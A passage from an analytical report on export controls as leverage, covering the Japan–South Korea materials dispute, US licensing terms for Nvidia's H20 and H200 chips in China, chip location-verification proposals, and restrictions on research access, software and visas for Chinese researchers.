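Kim reports no outright refusals, yet Korean companies changed what they bought. He argues that a licence requirement gives a buyer a reason to stock up now, in case a licence is refused later, but also a reason to find another supplier, because the extra paperwork makes each purchase more expensive. A company that gets 94 percent of its photoresist from Japan has few other suppliers, so it builds up stocks. Hydrogen fluoride was easier to buy elsewhere.

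Nobody can observe how much companies feared a refusal, so Kim inferred it from press coverage of the dispute:

π = Φ(−1.804 + 0.226 × ln(N + 1))

Here π is the probability that companies assigned to a refusal, N is the number of news articles about the dispute in a two-week period, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. π peaked at 44.5 percent in the first half of August 2019, when there were 1,617 articles. It had fallen to 3.6 percent by late 2020, when there were none.

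Kim chose the two constants to make his simulated imports resemble the real ones, so the peak is not independent evidence of fear. The peak is also implausibly high if taken literally, which makes the size of the effect less credible than its direction. A company facing a 44.5 percent risk of refusal every two weeks would have only a 17 percent chance of getting through six weeks without one.

His account fits photoresist better than hydrogen fluoride. METI issued no individual licences in July 2019, so Korean companies had to wait, and the 83 percent fall in their purchases of Japanese hydrogen fluoride that month could not have been their choice. The slow review of liquid hydrogen fluoride had the same effect as a four-month ban.

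In July, buyers were probably stocking up mostly on ordinary photoresist, which needed no licence, in case Japan extended the rules. Photoresist quantities rose about as much as values that month, and EUV photoresist was a tiny part of the total. Haggard and Kim describe a September 2019 survey of 1,051 South Korean manufacturers, in which 78 percent expected no effect from Japan's measures. But 60 percent of the chipmakers surveyed expected disruption at their subcontractors.

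A licence requirement can therefore put pressure on companies even if the government eventually grants most licences. The share METI granted is harder to determine because nobody published the number of applications. CISTEC argued in Japan's defence that although METI had approved only three exports of EUV photoresist and two of hydrogen fluoride gas by 1 November, exporters might not have applied for any more. This ambiguity helps the government imposing the rule, which can delay a shipment and still say that it has banned nothing. China later gained a similar advantage from its slow licensing of rare earths.

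### How South Korea replaced Japanese supply

The South Korean government raised its budget for materials and components from 827 billion won in 2019 to 2.1 trillion won in 2020. By January 2020, the Korean company Soulbrain could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chipmaking. Kim's figures imply that South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride roughly halved, which suggests that domestic producers filled much of the gap. Makioka and Zhang see less change in total imports and more buying from Taiwan and the United States.

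Korean producers seem to have had much of the necessary technology already. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) found that listed companies able to make the restricted materials added production capacity and sold more, but did not spend more on research and development. The paper also found no evidence that government subsidies increased research spending, although subsidised firms became more profitable. Korean producers had probably lacked customers willing to switch from a Japanese supplier that worked well.

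Japan bore some of the cost. The share price of Stella Chemifa, a Japanese hydrogen fluoride maker, fell 16 percent in five weeks. Makioka and Zhang found that at four Japanese chemical companies, the parent companies' sales fell each year from 2019 to 2021, while their South Korean subsidiaries' sales grew. Four companies are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that Japanese firms kept some of their customers by moving production to South Korea.

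Hydrogen fluoride was much easier to replace than EUV photoresist, so it had a lower s in the formula given earlier. Yet Japan made exporters wait longest for hydrogen fluoride, and in December 2019 it allowed three-year bulk licences again for some photoresist sales. A government trying to extract a concession would normally put the tighter limits on the product that was harder to replace. This is some of the best evidence that concern about weapons was more than a pretext, although Japan may also have wanted to protect its most valuable photoresist business.

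### Retaliation and reversal

South Korea did not back down on the court rulings. In August 2019, it announced that it would end the General Security of Military Information Agreement, under which it shared military intelligence with Japan. This alarmed the United States, which relied on both countries to help it watch North Korea. In November, hours before the pact would have expired, South Korea suspended the decision. Japanese and South Korean officials resumed formal talks on export controls on 16 December, and Japan relaxed the photoresist rules four days later. South Korea may have gained more by threatening to end the pact than Japan had gained by imposing the licence requirements.

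South Korea also removed Japan from its own list of trusted destinations and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in September 2019. It argued that the licences caused unnecessary delay, uncertainty and cost, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-Japan Engage in Full-Scale Legal Battle Over Export Controls at WTO*. Japan replied that export controls concerned national security and were not for the WTO to judge. CISTEC added that if requiring individual licences broke trade rules, South Korea was breaking them too, since it now required such licences for most controlled exports to Japan. The WTO set up a panel in July 2020, but the dispute ended before the panel ruled.

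The dispute was settled in March 2023, under a new South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol. On 6 March, his government announced that a Korean foundation would compensate the forced-labour victims in place of the Japanese companies. Ten days later, METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) announced a return to bulk licences for the three materials. METI credited improvements in South Korea's export controls and noted that Seoul would withdraw its WTO complaint, but did not mention forced labour. South Korea completed the withdrawal on 23 March (The Korea Times, 2023), and Japan restored South Korea to its list of trusted destinations on 21 July.

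Japan thus got much of what it had wanted on compensation, but nearly four years after it changed the rules. By then, South Korean companies had long since found other sources of hydrogen fluoride, and photoresist imports had recovered. Yoon's wish for better relations with Japan explains the settlement more easily than licence requirements that were no longer hurting South Korea. Japan could restore its old rules within weeks, but it could not count on recovering the hydrogen fluoride trade because the new Korean plants remained.

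### Taiwan and South Africa

South Africa does not recognise Taiwan diplomatically, but Taiwan has an office in Pretoria that works much like an embassy. According to African Business (2025), South Africa asked Taiwan in 2023 to move the office out of the capital, allegedly under pressure from China. In July 2025, South Africa downgraded the office and renamed it the Taipei Commercial Office in Johannesburg, although the staff were still in Pretoria.

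On 23 September 2025, Taiwan's economics ministry, citing national security, announced that exporters would need approval to send 47 products to South Africa, including integrated circuits, memory chips and wafers. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) described this as the first time Taiwan had used its chip industry as a weapon against a close ally of China. The rule was due to take effect in late November, after a two-month public notice period.

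Taiwan withdrew the announcement on 25 September, before the notice period had formally begun. Its foreign ministry said South Africa had agreed to talks about the office, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan suspends tech export rules after S. Africa agrees to talk* (2025). African Business mentions another possible reason. Officials reportedly feared that interfering with chip sales would damage confidence in TSMC, Taiwan's dominant chipmaker, whose customers around the world mattered far more to Taiwan than the dispute with South Africa.

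The direct cost to South Africa would have been tiny. Taiwan sold it about $4 million of the listed products in 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2025), and South African buyers could have obtained Taiwanese chips through distributors elsewhere or inside finished electronics. South Africa may have worried about wider restrictions, but agreeing to talks also let it end the threat while conceding little, because Taiwan accepted talks without a commitment to leave the office where it was.

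In November 2025, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said that chip export controls were still among the measures under assessment. South African members of parliament backed moving Taiwan's office from Pretoria to Johannesburg in October 2026, as The Rio Times' *SA MPs Back Taiwan Office Move on 14 October* (2026) reported, and the next month South Africa's foreign minister told parliament that the relocation was not negotiable. The office was still in Pretoria, with its old nameplate and tax exemptions. According to *南非要求“台灣代表處”遷址三年未果，雙方陷僵局* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the main obstacle to removing it was that Taiwan owned the building and South Africa's constitution protects property.

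## AI chips and foreign-owned factories in China, licensed on terms

Governments can also use licences to set terms for trade they allow. Since 2025, the United States has offered to let Nvidia sell certain AI chips in China if the government gets a share of the proceeds and the chips stay within limits on performance and quantity. It has let Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC keep running their chip factories in China under approvals that they must renew every year. American lawmakers and researchers also want to build controls into the chips, so that they can verify their location or stop working when a licence expires.

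### The H20 and the 15 percent share

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and it designed the H20 to fit under American limits on exports to China. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Operations on longer numbers are more precise and need more circuitry, so multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of chip on one scale. The H20 can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one of BIS's October 2023 thresholds started.

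| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB per second | Licence required since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | about 180 GB | about 8 TB per second | Presumption of denial; Congress is considering an 18-month ban |

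Training a large AI model depends mostly on a chip's processing performance. Running a finished model often depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new piece of text. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance but only 1.2 times its bandwidth, so the H20 was a poor chip for training but a good one for running models.

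*Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay by Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says US officials came to see this as a gap in the rules. In April 2025, BIS sent letters to Nvidia, AMD and Intel requiring licences for chips of this kind, with a presumption of denial. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Chinese companies lost future deliveries, but the H20s they already had kept working.

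The restriction lasted about three months. In July, Nvidia said the government had assured the company it would grant licences, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the change to that year's trade truce with China. In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips.

Lawyers raised two objections. The US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was a tax rather than a fee for a service. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licences, forbids charging a fee for considering an application. The government could answer that the companies had agreed to pay voluntarily, but that is hard to call voluntary if the licence depends on it. No court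 settled the matter. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest grounds to sue, but they needed the licences. Nvidia later told investors that officials expected the 15 percent but had published no rule requiring it.

The arrangement also weakened the security argument for the restriction, because a payment to the US Treasury did not make the H20 any safer to sell in August than it had been in April. European governments had accused Reagan of a similar inconsistency over the Siberian pipeline in 1982.

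In late July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had security weaknesses, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, and a 15 percent share of that would have been $7.5 million.

### The terms for the H200

In December 2025, after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. BIS turned this into a licensing policy in January 2026. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes per second, limits that the H200 meets but Blackwell chips exceed.

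The exporter must also show that the sales will not cause shortages for American customers. For each product, the total processing performance it sends to China cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips to confirm that they perform as declared. Chinese buyers must have security procedures, keep the chips away from military users and screen anyone who will use them remotely.

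The government collects its share as a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could charge 25 percent. An import tariff is not covered by the literal wording of either the constitutional ban on export taxes or the ban on licence fees. A challenger could still argue that it is an export tax in substance, because the chips enter the country only to be exported.

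The conditions slowed sales. Triolo writes that because of them, BIS had approved no exports by late February 2026. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Yet three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). If they are right, the same written policy led to almost no approvals in February and faster approvals later, depending on how officials applied it.

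### Beijing's own limits

The United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. China then required its own import approvals. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips. Most of these had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, they were to be kept in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them.

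Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. At roughly $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys fewer than 100,000, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales or the 600,000 estimate is too high.

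Beijing's refusals are relevant to the main argument for selling, which is that the United States should not give up the Chinese market. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, made that argument for years. Triolo also favours continued sales. He would replace fixed thresholds with a sliding scale that raises the permitted performance as the best chips improve, so that American firms can keep selling in China while it remains behind the frontier. He thinks the controls have pushed China to build up its own chip industry and cost American firms income they could have spent on research.

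Looser American rules cannot restore Nvidia's market in China if Beijing won't let the chips in. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. Supporters of sales can reply that China had less reason to think this way before the controls began in 2022. Both claims are plausible, so restoring sales might have worked early on but may not work now.

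The case also complicates Hirschman's point that importers lobby to keep a trade going. Chinese internet companies wanted the H200, and Beijing overrode them. A government willing to make its own companies go without has already accepted much of the harm that the other side could threaten.

Chinese companies had been able to rent time on advanced chips in data centres abroad. American policy tightened again on 19 November, when a BIS rule began requiring a licence to supply chips to any data centre that the seller knows will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, a small fraction of a large data centre.

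Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which suggests that the White House no longer wanted to leave the matter to the licensing agency. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, far more than Nvidia was earning from licensed sales to China.

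### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China

Some of the most productive chip factories in China belong to companies from South Korea and Taiwan. Samsung's factory in Xi'an makes flash memory, the kind that stores data in phones. SK Hynix makes working memory for computers in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. Industry estimates have suggested that Xi'an makes around 40 percent of Samsung's flash memory and Wuxi a similar share of SK Hynix's working memory. TSMC's smaller plant in Nanjing makes older generations of processors.

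All these plants use American equipment, so the controls of October 2022 threatened them along with their Chinese competitors. BIS first gave the companies temporary exemptions. It then named Samsung and SK Hynix "validated end users" in 2023, and TSMC's Nanjing plant in 2024. Once BIS has vetted a validated end user's factory, any supplier can send it an agreed range of goods without applying for a licence. The permission had no end date, so the companies could plan several years of investment.

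On 29 August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the permission from Samsung and SK Hynix in 120 days. It withdrew TSMC's on the same schedule, with effect from 31 December. BIS described the permission as a loophole that put American firms at a disadvantage, since no American-owned factory in China had it. It said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. It estimated that the change would bring about 1,000 more licence applications a year.

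So many separate applications could have stopped production, because a factory cannot wait up to 90 days to replace a broken pump. Around the end of 2025, the United States instead granted each company an approval covering all of 2026. TSMC said its suppliers could ship controlled items to Nanjing without individual licences, much as before. Production continued, and the main change was that the permission now had an end date and did not cover expansion.

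The ban on upgrades works slowly. A memory maker stays competitive by moving every couple of years to a new generation that fits more data onto each wafer. A plant that cannot do this keeps making the same chips at about the same cost while competitors' costs fall. The company loses little in the first year, but after five or six the plant may hardly be worth running. Upgrades are also hard to define. Replacing a worn-out machine with the current model often raises output, so officials have to decide whether the purchase counts as maintenance or expansion.

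Requiring annual approval discourages investment even when a company expects to get it. If a company sees a 90 percent chance of renewal each year, the chance of five renewals in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. At those odds, few boards would spend several billion dollars on equipment that takes five years to pay for itself. The United States can therefore limit the growth of these plants without refusing any approvals.

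The measure puts more pressure on allied companies than on China. If the plants decline, China would lose some future production and jobs, but Chinese memory makers would gain customers. China could do nothing to restore the old permission, so the measure is a form of denial. It does give Washington leverage over Seoul and Taipei at each December renewal, although the United States has not publicly tied renewal to any concession.

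### Permission built into the product

An ordinary export licence is hard to enforce once the goods have left the country. BIS can check on a buyer, refuse it further licences or put it on the Entity List, but it cannot take a chip back. Some engineers have therefore looked for ways to build enforcement of the terms into the product itself.

Machine tools, which cut metal into precise shapes, already have a simple version of this. The best can make parts for missiles or for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. DMG Mori and other Japanese makers fit many of these machines with a relocation lock. If a sensor detects that someone has moved the machine, its controls stop working until the maker has checked the new site and unlocked them. A factory that rearranges its floor therefore has to wait for the maker before it can restart. The lock has no effect if the machine is not moved, and it does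 not need to report what the owner is making.

BIS has also put conditions on how buyers use machine tools. CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls*, a study based on interviews with officials and companies, describes licences that limited what a machine could make and required the buyer to print a record of the machine's work for BIS. The study considers replacing this with a digital system that would check each user's identity, monitor the machine's activity and let someone shut it down remotely.

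Most of those interviewed thought this would suit only a small range of products. Current and former officials doubted that licensing agencies had the staff or skill to read the data, and many preferred that manufacturers monitor it and report anything suspicious. Companies worried about the cost, which would be hardest on small firms, and about leaks of commercial secrets. They also expected to lose sales wherever a foreign competitor offered a similar machine without the device. Buyers would probably accept the device only if they had no alternative, so it is most practical for products that are already chokepoints.

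For AI chips, the proposal closest to use is location verification. The chip holds a secret digital key. A trusted server in a known place sends it a message, the chip signs the message with its key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay puts an upper limit on the distance:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer comes back in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow this down to a region, though not to a street address. A slow network makes a chip seem farther away than it is, so the check may sometimes fail to confirm that a chip is in a permitted country even when it is. Someone then has to follow up with questions or a visit.

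The chip industry has been sceptical in public. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the requirements, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the technique's requirements, which are little more than a protected key and an internet connection.

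Researchers at RAND and the Center for a New American Security have studied a more ambitious proposal, a chip that needs a renewable licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue a digitally signed permit for a fixed period or a fixed amount of computing. When the permit ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner installed a new one. A government could then restrict chips it had already allowed a company to export. If permits lasted 90 days and expired on different dates, the average chip would be disabled 45 days after renewals stopped.

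Renewable licences would suit graduated pressure because they would be easy to reverse, with a new permit able to restore a chip within minutes. They would also alarm buyers, since a data centre in a friendly country would depend on another government's continued approval and on the issuing system never failing. An attacker who gained control of that system might be able to shut down thousands of chips at once. Nvidia made a similar argument in August 2025, when it said that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit a built-in way to disable a chip. The designs would also need years of testing against skilled attackers with physical access to the hardware, and they would do little about the millions of chips already sold without them.

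Buyers may react to a proposed tracking feature before it exists. When China's regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips. China also wanted to promote its own chipmakers and may have welcomed the excuse. Still, the episode shows that a proposal aimed at smugglers can give a foreign government grounds to reject legal sales.

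### The AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act

Congress is close to putting some of these terms into law. On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It includes language from the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report that the House could vote within days. They also report that the measures gained support after revelations that Huang had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang told Congress he had shared no sensitive information.

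Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025 in response to Trump's decision on the H200. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the original bill covered chips at least as capable as the H20. Before licensing a sale to China or another country of concern, the administration would have to notify Congress, which would have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the process copies the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976.

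That precedent is weak because the president can veto a joint resolution. Congress would normally need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale, and it has never blocked an arms sale this way. The 30 days would mostly add delay and publicity. Mast can already create some publicity under existing law, which he used in November 2026 to release information about Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications for China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

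The December text goes beyond review. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make BIS require licences for remote access to AI chips. The H200 is a generation older, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Washington still allows its sale case by case.

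A statutory ban is much harder to reverse than a BIS policy. Trump restored H20 sales within three months and relaxed the rules on the H200 after a summit, but under the bill he could not offer Blackwell to Xi during the 18 months without going back to Congress. This makes the ban a more reliable way to deny China the chips, but less useful for bargaining. It expires whatever Beijing does, so it does not reward any change in Chinese conduct. By then, however, Blackwell will be well behind Nvidia's newest chips, so selling it would give up less of the US lead. The effect could resemble Triolo's sliding scale, even though the bill's supporters want tighter controls and he wants looser ones.

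The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. An amendment filed in the US House of Representatives (2026) on 28 June contains a detailed version. It would require the Commerce Department, within a year of passage, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported to any foreign country, including allies. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. A manufacturer could meet that requirement without giving anyone the power to switch the chip off.

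Periodic on-site audits count as a security mechanism in the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department could also choose company attestations or location signals. The March text limits the duty to what is practicable with techniques that are feasible when the law passes. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a year is too long and that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as they are for nuclear sites. The wide choice of mechanisms answers much of the industry's complaint about untested technology, but a department reluctant to burden exporters could settle for scheduled visits and paperwork, which would add little to the checks BIS already makes.

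## Restricting research access and intellectual property licences

Export controls can restrict the transfer of knowledge as well as goods. The United States requires licences before some foreign researchers in American laboratories may see controlled technology. It has also cut Chinese universities off from American software and refused visas to some of their graduates. American and British rules have kept Arm, a British company, from licensing some of its processor designs to Chinese customers. Knowledge is hard to take back once shared, because people remember what they have learned and companies can keep using designs they already have.

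### Deemed exports in a laboratory

Under the deemed-export rule, an American laboratory needs a licence to show a Chinese doctoral student any technology that it would need a licence to send to China. The rule covers source code, which people can read and modify, but not object code, the form that a computer runs. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, licence applications of all kinds took an average of 62 days in 2025, a long wait for a laboratory trying to hire.

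Most students never need a licence because the rules exempt research meant for open publication, known as fundamental research. Research qualifies only if the scientists have not accepted any secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. Caltech's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that educational technology is also exempt. Stony Brook University tells its staff that most university research involves no deemed exports.

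The exemption has two limits that matter for chip research. A project no longer counts as fundamental research if a sponsor can veto publication. The exemption also covers only the results of a project, not secret information that goes into it. If a toolmaker gives a university the confidential settings for an etching machine, those settings remain controlled even if the university plans to publish everything it learns with them.

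The research exemption does little for companies because they keep most of their know-how secret. Chip companies received a separate exemption in October 2022, when BIS left deemed exports out of its new licence requirements for advanced chip and chipmaking technology. Under those rules, an American company needs a licence to send a controlled design to China, but not to show it to a Chinese engineer in California.

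The U.S. Department of Commerce OIG's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) explains the reasoning behind the exemption. Officials thought the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that some employees would pass technology to China. When BIS asked for public comments, most commenters supported the exemption. They warned that licensing would make it harder to recruit skilled people and would force companies to remove experienced staff from projects.

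The auditors did not dispute the decision, but objected that BIS had no plan to reduce the risk. BIS relied on companies to control access to their own secrets and had no programme to check whether they did. It agreed to contact the companies more often. Companies have a strong commercial reason to guard their designs, though they may worry less than the government about a leak that helps China's armed forces without reducing their sales.

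### Harbin loses MATLAB

MATLAB is a program that engineers use for calculation, modelling and simulation. MathWorks, an American company, sells it to universities worldwide, and most Chinese universities could buy it freely. The Harbin Institute of Technology, a leading engineering university in north-eastern China, could no longer buy it freely after BIS put the institute on the Entity List in mid-2020. Officials wrote in the Federal Register (2020) that the institute had sought to use American technology for Chinese missile programmes.

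Baker McKenzie's *US Government Adds Thirty-Three Entities Located in China* explains that the listing required a licence for every item under BIS's jurisdiction, with a presumption of denial and none of the usual exceptions. BIS published the rule on 5 June. By 12 June, the Chinese press was discussing the loss of MATLAB at the institute and at Harbin Engineering University, which BIS had listed at the same time.

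Software that depends on its maker's servers for activation can stop working much sooner than a machine that is short of parts. But Harbin's researchers had alternatives. *US military ban locks two Chinese universities out of popular software* reports that students said they could turn to other programs, including open-source ones. GNU Octave, an open-source program, runs much of the code written for MATLAB. But it has no full equivalent of Simulink, MathWorks' companion program for simulating control systems, which matters more than MATLAB for work on missiles and aircraft.

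Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese telecoms industry association, expected the ban to cause only short-term inconvenience. He predicted that it would push China to develop similar tools, according to *Chinese FM responds to MATLAB's ban on two Chinese universities* (2020), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Chinese developers have since released several. It is unclear how well they replace MATLAB at Harbin, since people who still wanted the original may have found ways to get it.

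The South China Morning Post found tender documents showing that another listed institution, Beihang University, an aerospace university in Beijing, obtained MATLAB and other American software through third parties in China. Trade lawyers told the newspaper that this was a common way around the rules. Software is even easier to smuggle than chips because a reseller can copy it at almost no cost.

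Listing is also hard to undo. An organisation can petition for removal, but until it succeeds it depends on licences, which have become very rare. Between April and December 2025, BIS granted 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for unusual situations such as closing down operations in sanctioned countries. The Biden administration had granted more than 2,100, most of them for SMIC and Huawei.

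### Visas for Chinese researchers

The United States can also keep researchers out of the country. In June 2018, the State Department began limiting some Chinese graduate students to one-year visas instead of five-year ones. The limit covered fields such as robotics, aviation and advanced manufacturing. Students could still finish their degrees, but if they went home for a holiday, they had to apply for a new visa and might not get back in.

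President Trump went further on 29 May 2020 with Proclamation 10043, which barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces. The proclamation did not cover undergraduates. By September, the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. President Biden later kept the policy.

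Remco Zwetsloot, Emily Weinstein and Ryan Fedasiuk of Georgetown University estimated in *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (2021) that it would exclude 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who started American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year. The range is wide partly because the government did not publish a list of the institutions it had in mind. Students from Harbin could expect a refusal, but without a list others could not tell whether the restrictions applied to them.

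The number of Chinese students in the United States fell from about 373,000 in 2019–20 to 266,000 in 2024–25, according to the Institute of International Education's annual count. The visa rules can explain only part of the decline. The pandemic closed borders and consulates, Chinese universities improved, and many families may have decided that the United States was unwelcoming or unsafe.

### What happened to the research

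Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues tried to separate political tension from these other causes in *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024). They used researchers' CVs and publications, mostly from before the pandemic, to compare students and scientists who had Chinese names with those who did not. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme. Those who attended became 4 percent less likely to stay in the country afterwards. In both cases, more went to other English-speaking countries.

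Flynn and colleagues also found that scientists in China cited American research less, with no clear fall in their publications. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2 to 6 percent less productive. If these estimates are right, the early effects hurt American science at least as much as Chinese science. But the estimates reflect the whole political climate, including the trade war, so they don't isolate the effect of the one-year visas.

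Two other studies measure the effect of investigations into scientists' links with China. Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied the US National Institutes of Health, which in 2018 began asking universities about researchers with undisclosed foreign ties. They used publications from 2010 to 2021 by more than 113,000 scientists to compare Americans who had worked with partners in China and those who had partners in other countries. The output of those with Chinese partners fell relative to the others, especially after adjusting for citations. The fall was larger in fields that relied more on the institutes' funding.

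*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, examines how the China Initiative affected Chinese researchers. The initiative, a US Justice Department campaign against economic espionage, began in 2018 and led to prosecutions of several academics. Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans went on to publish lower-quality papers, with less accomplished co-authors, than they otherwise would have. The effect was greatest for the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated.

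Aghion and colleagues therefore find harm to China, while Flynn and colleagues find little. The results are compatible, because losing American partners could hurt a small group of strong researchers without lowering the average number of papers across the country. That small group matters if the aim is to slow a rival's most advanced work. However, none of these studies isolates chip research, and a company's process engineers may learn much less from published science than academics do.

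### The Dutch plan to screen researchers

The Netherlands has spent four years trying to write a more systematic rule. Its education minister announced a screening system in 2022, and the government published a draft law, the *Wet screening kennisveiligheid*, in April 2025. Researchers, students and technical staff would have needed clearance before working with sensitive technology at a university or research institute. The fields included AI, quantum technology and microchips, according to Security Management's *Screening voor wetenschappers die met sensitieve kennis willen werken*.

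The Dutch government expected to screen 8,000 people a year, Pascoe (2026) reported in *Plan to screen students working with "sensitive tech" scrapped*. The government dropped the plan on 11 June 2026. In a letter to parliament, *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), education minister Rianne Letschert concluded that such broad screening was not feasible.

She gave several reasons. The draft did not define precisely enough which laboratories needed protection, so it could have led to far more checks than necessary. The government could not find enough people who understood both the latest science and national security to decide each case. Universities would also have had to publish which of their departments required screening, which would have shown foreign intelligence services where to look. The governing parties wanted to screen only people from outside Europe, but the government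 had already concluded that it could not legally do so.

Letschert also pointed out that sensitive knowledge could still leak through a partner company or a university in a neighbouring country. ASML, for instance, does research with universities and suppliers, so screening only the university staff on a joint project would achieve little. The Dutch draft had the same weakness as the American controls in the Soviet cases, because a person who could not get access in one place could try another.

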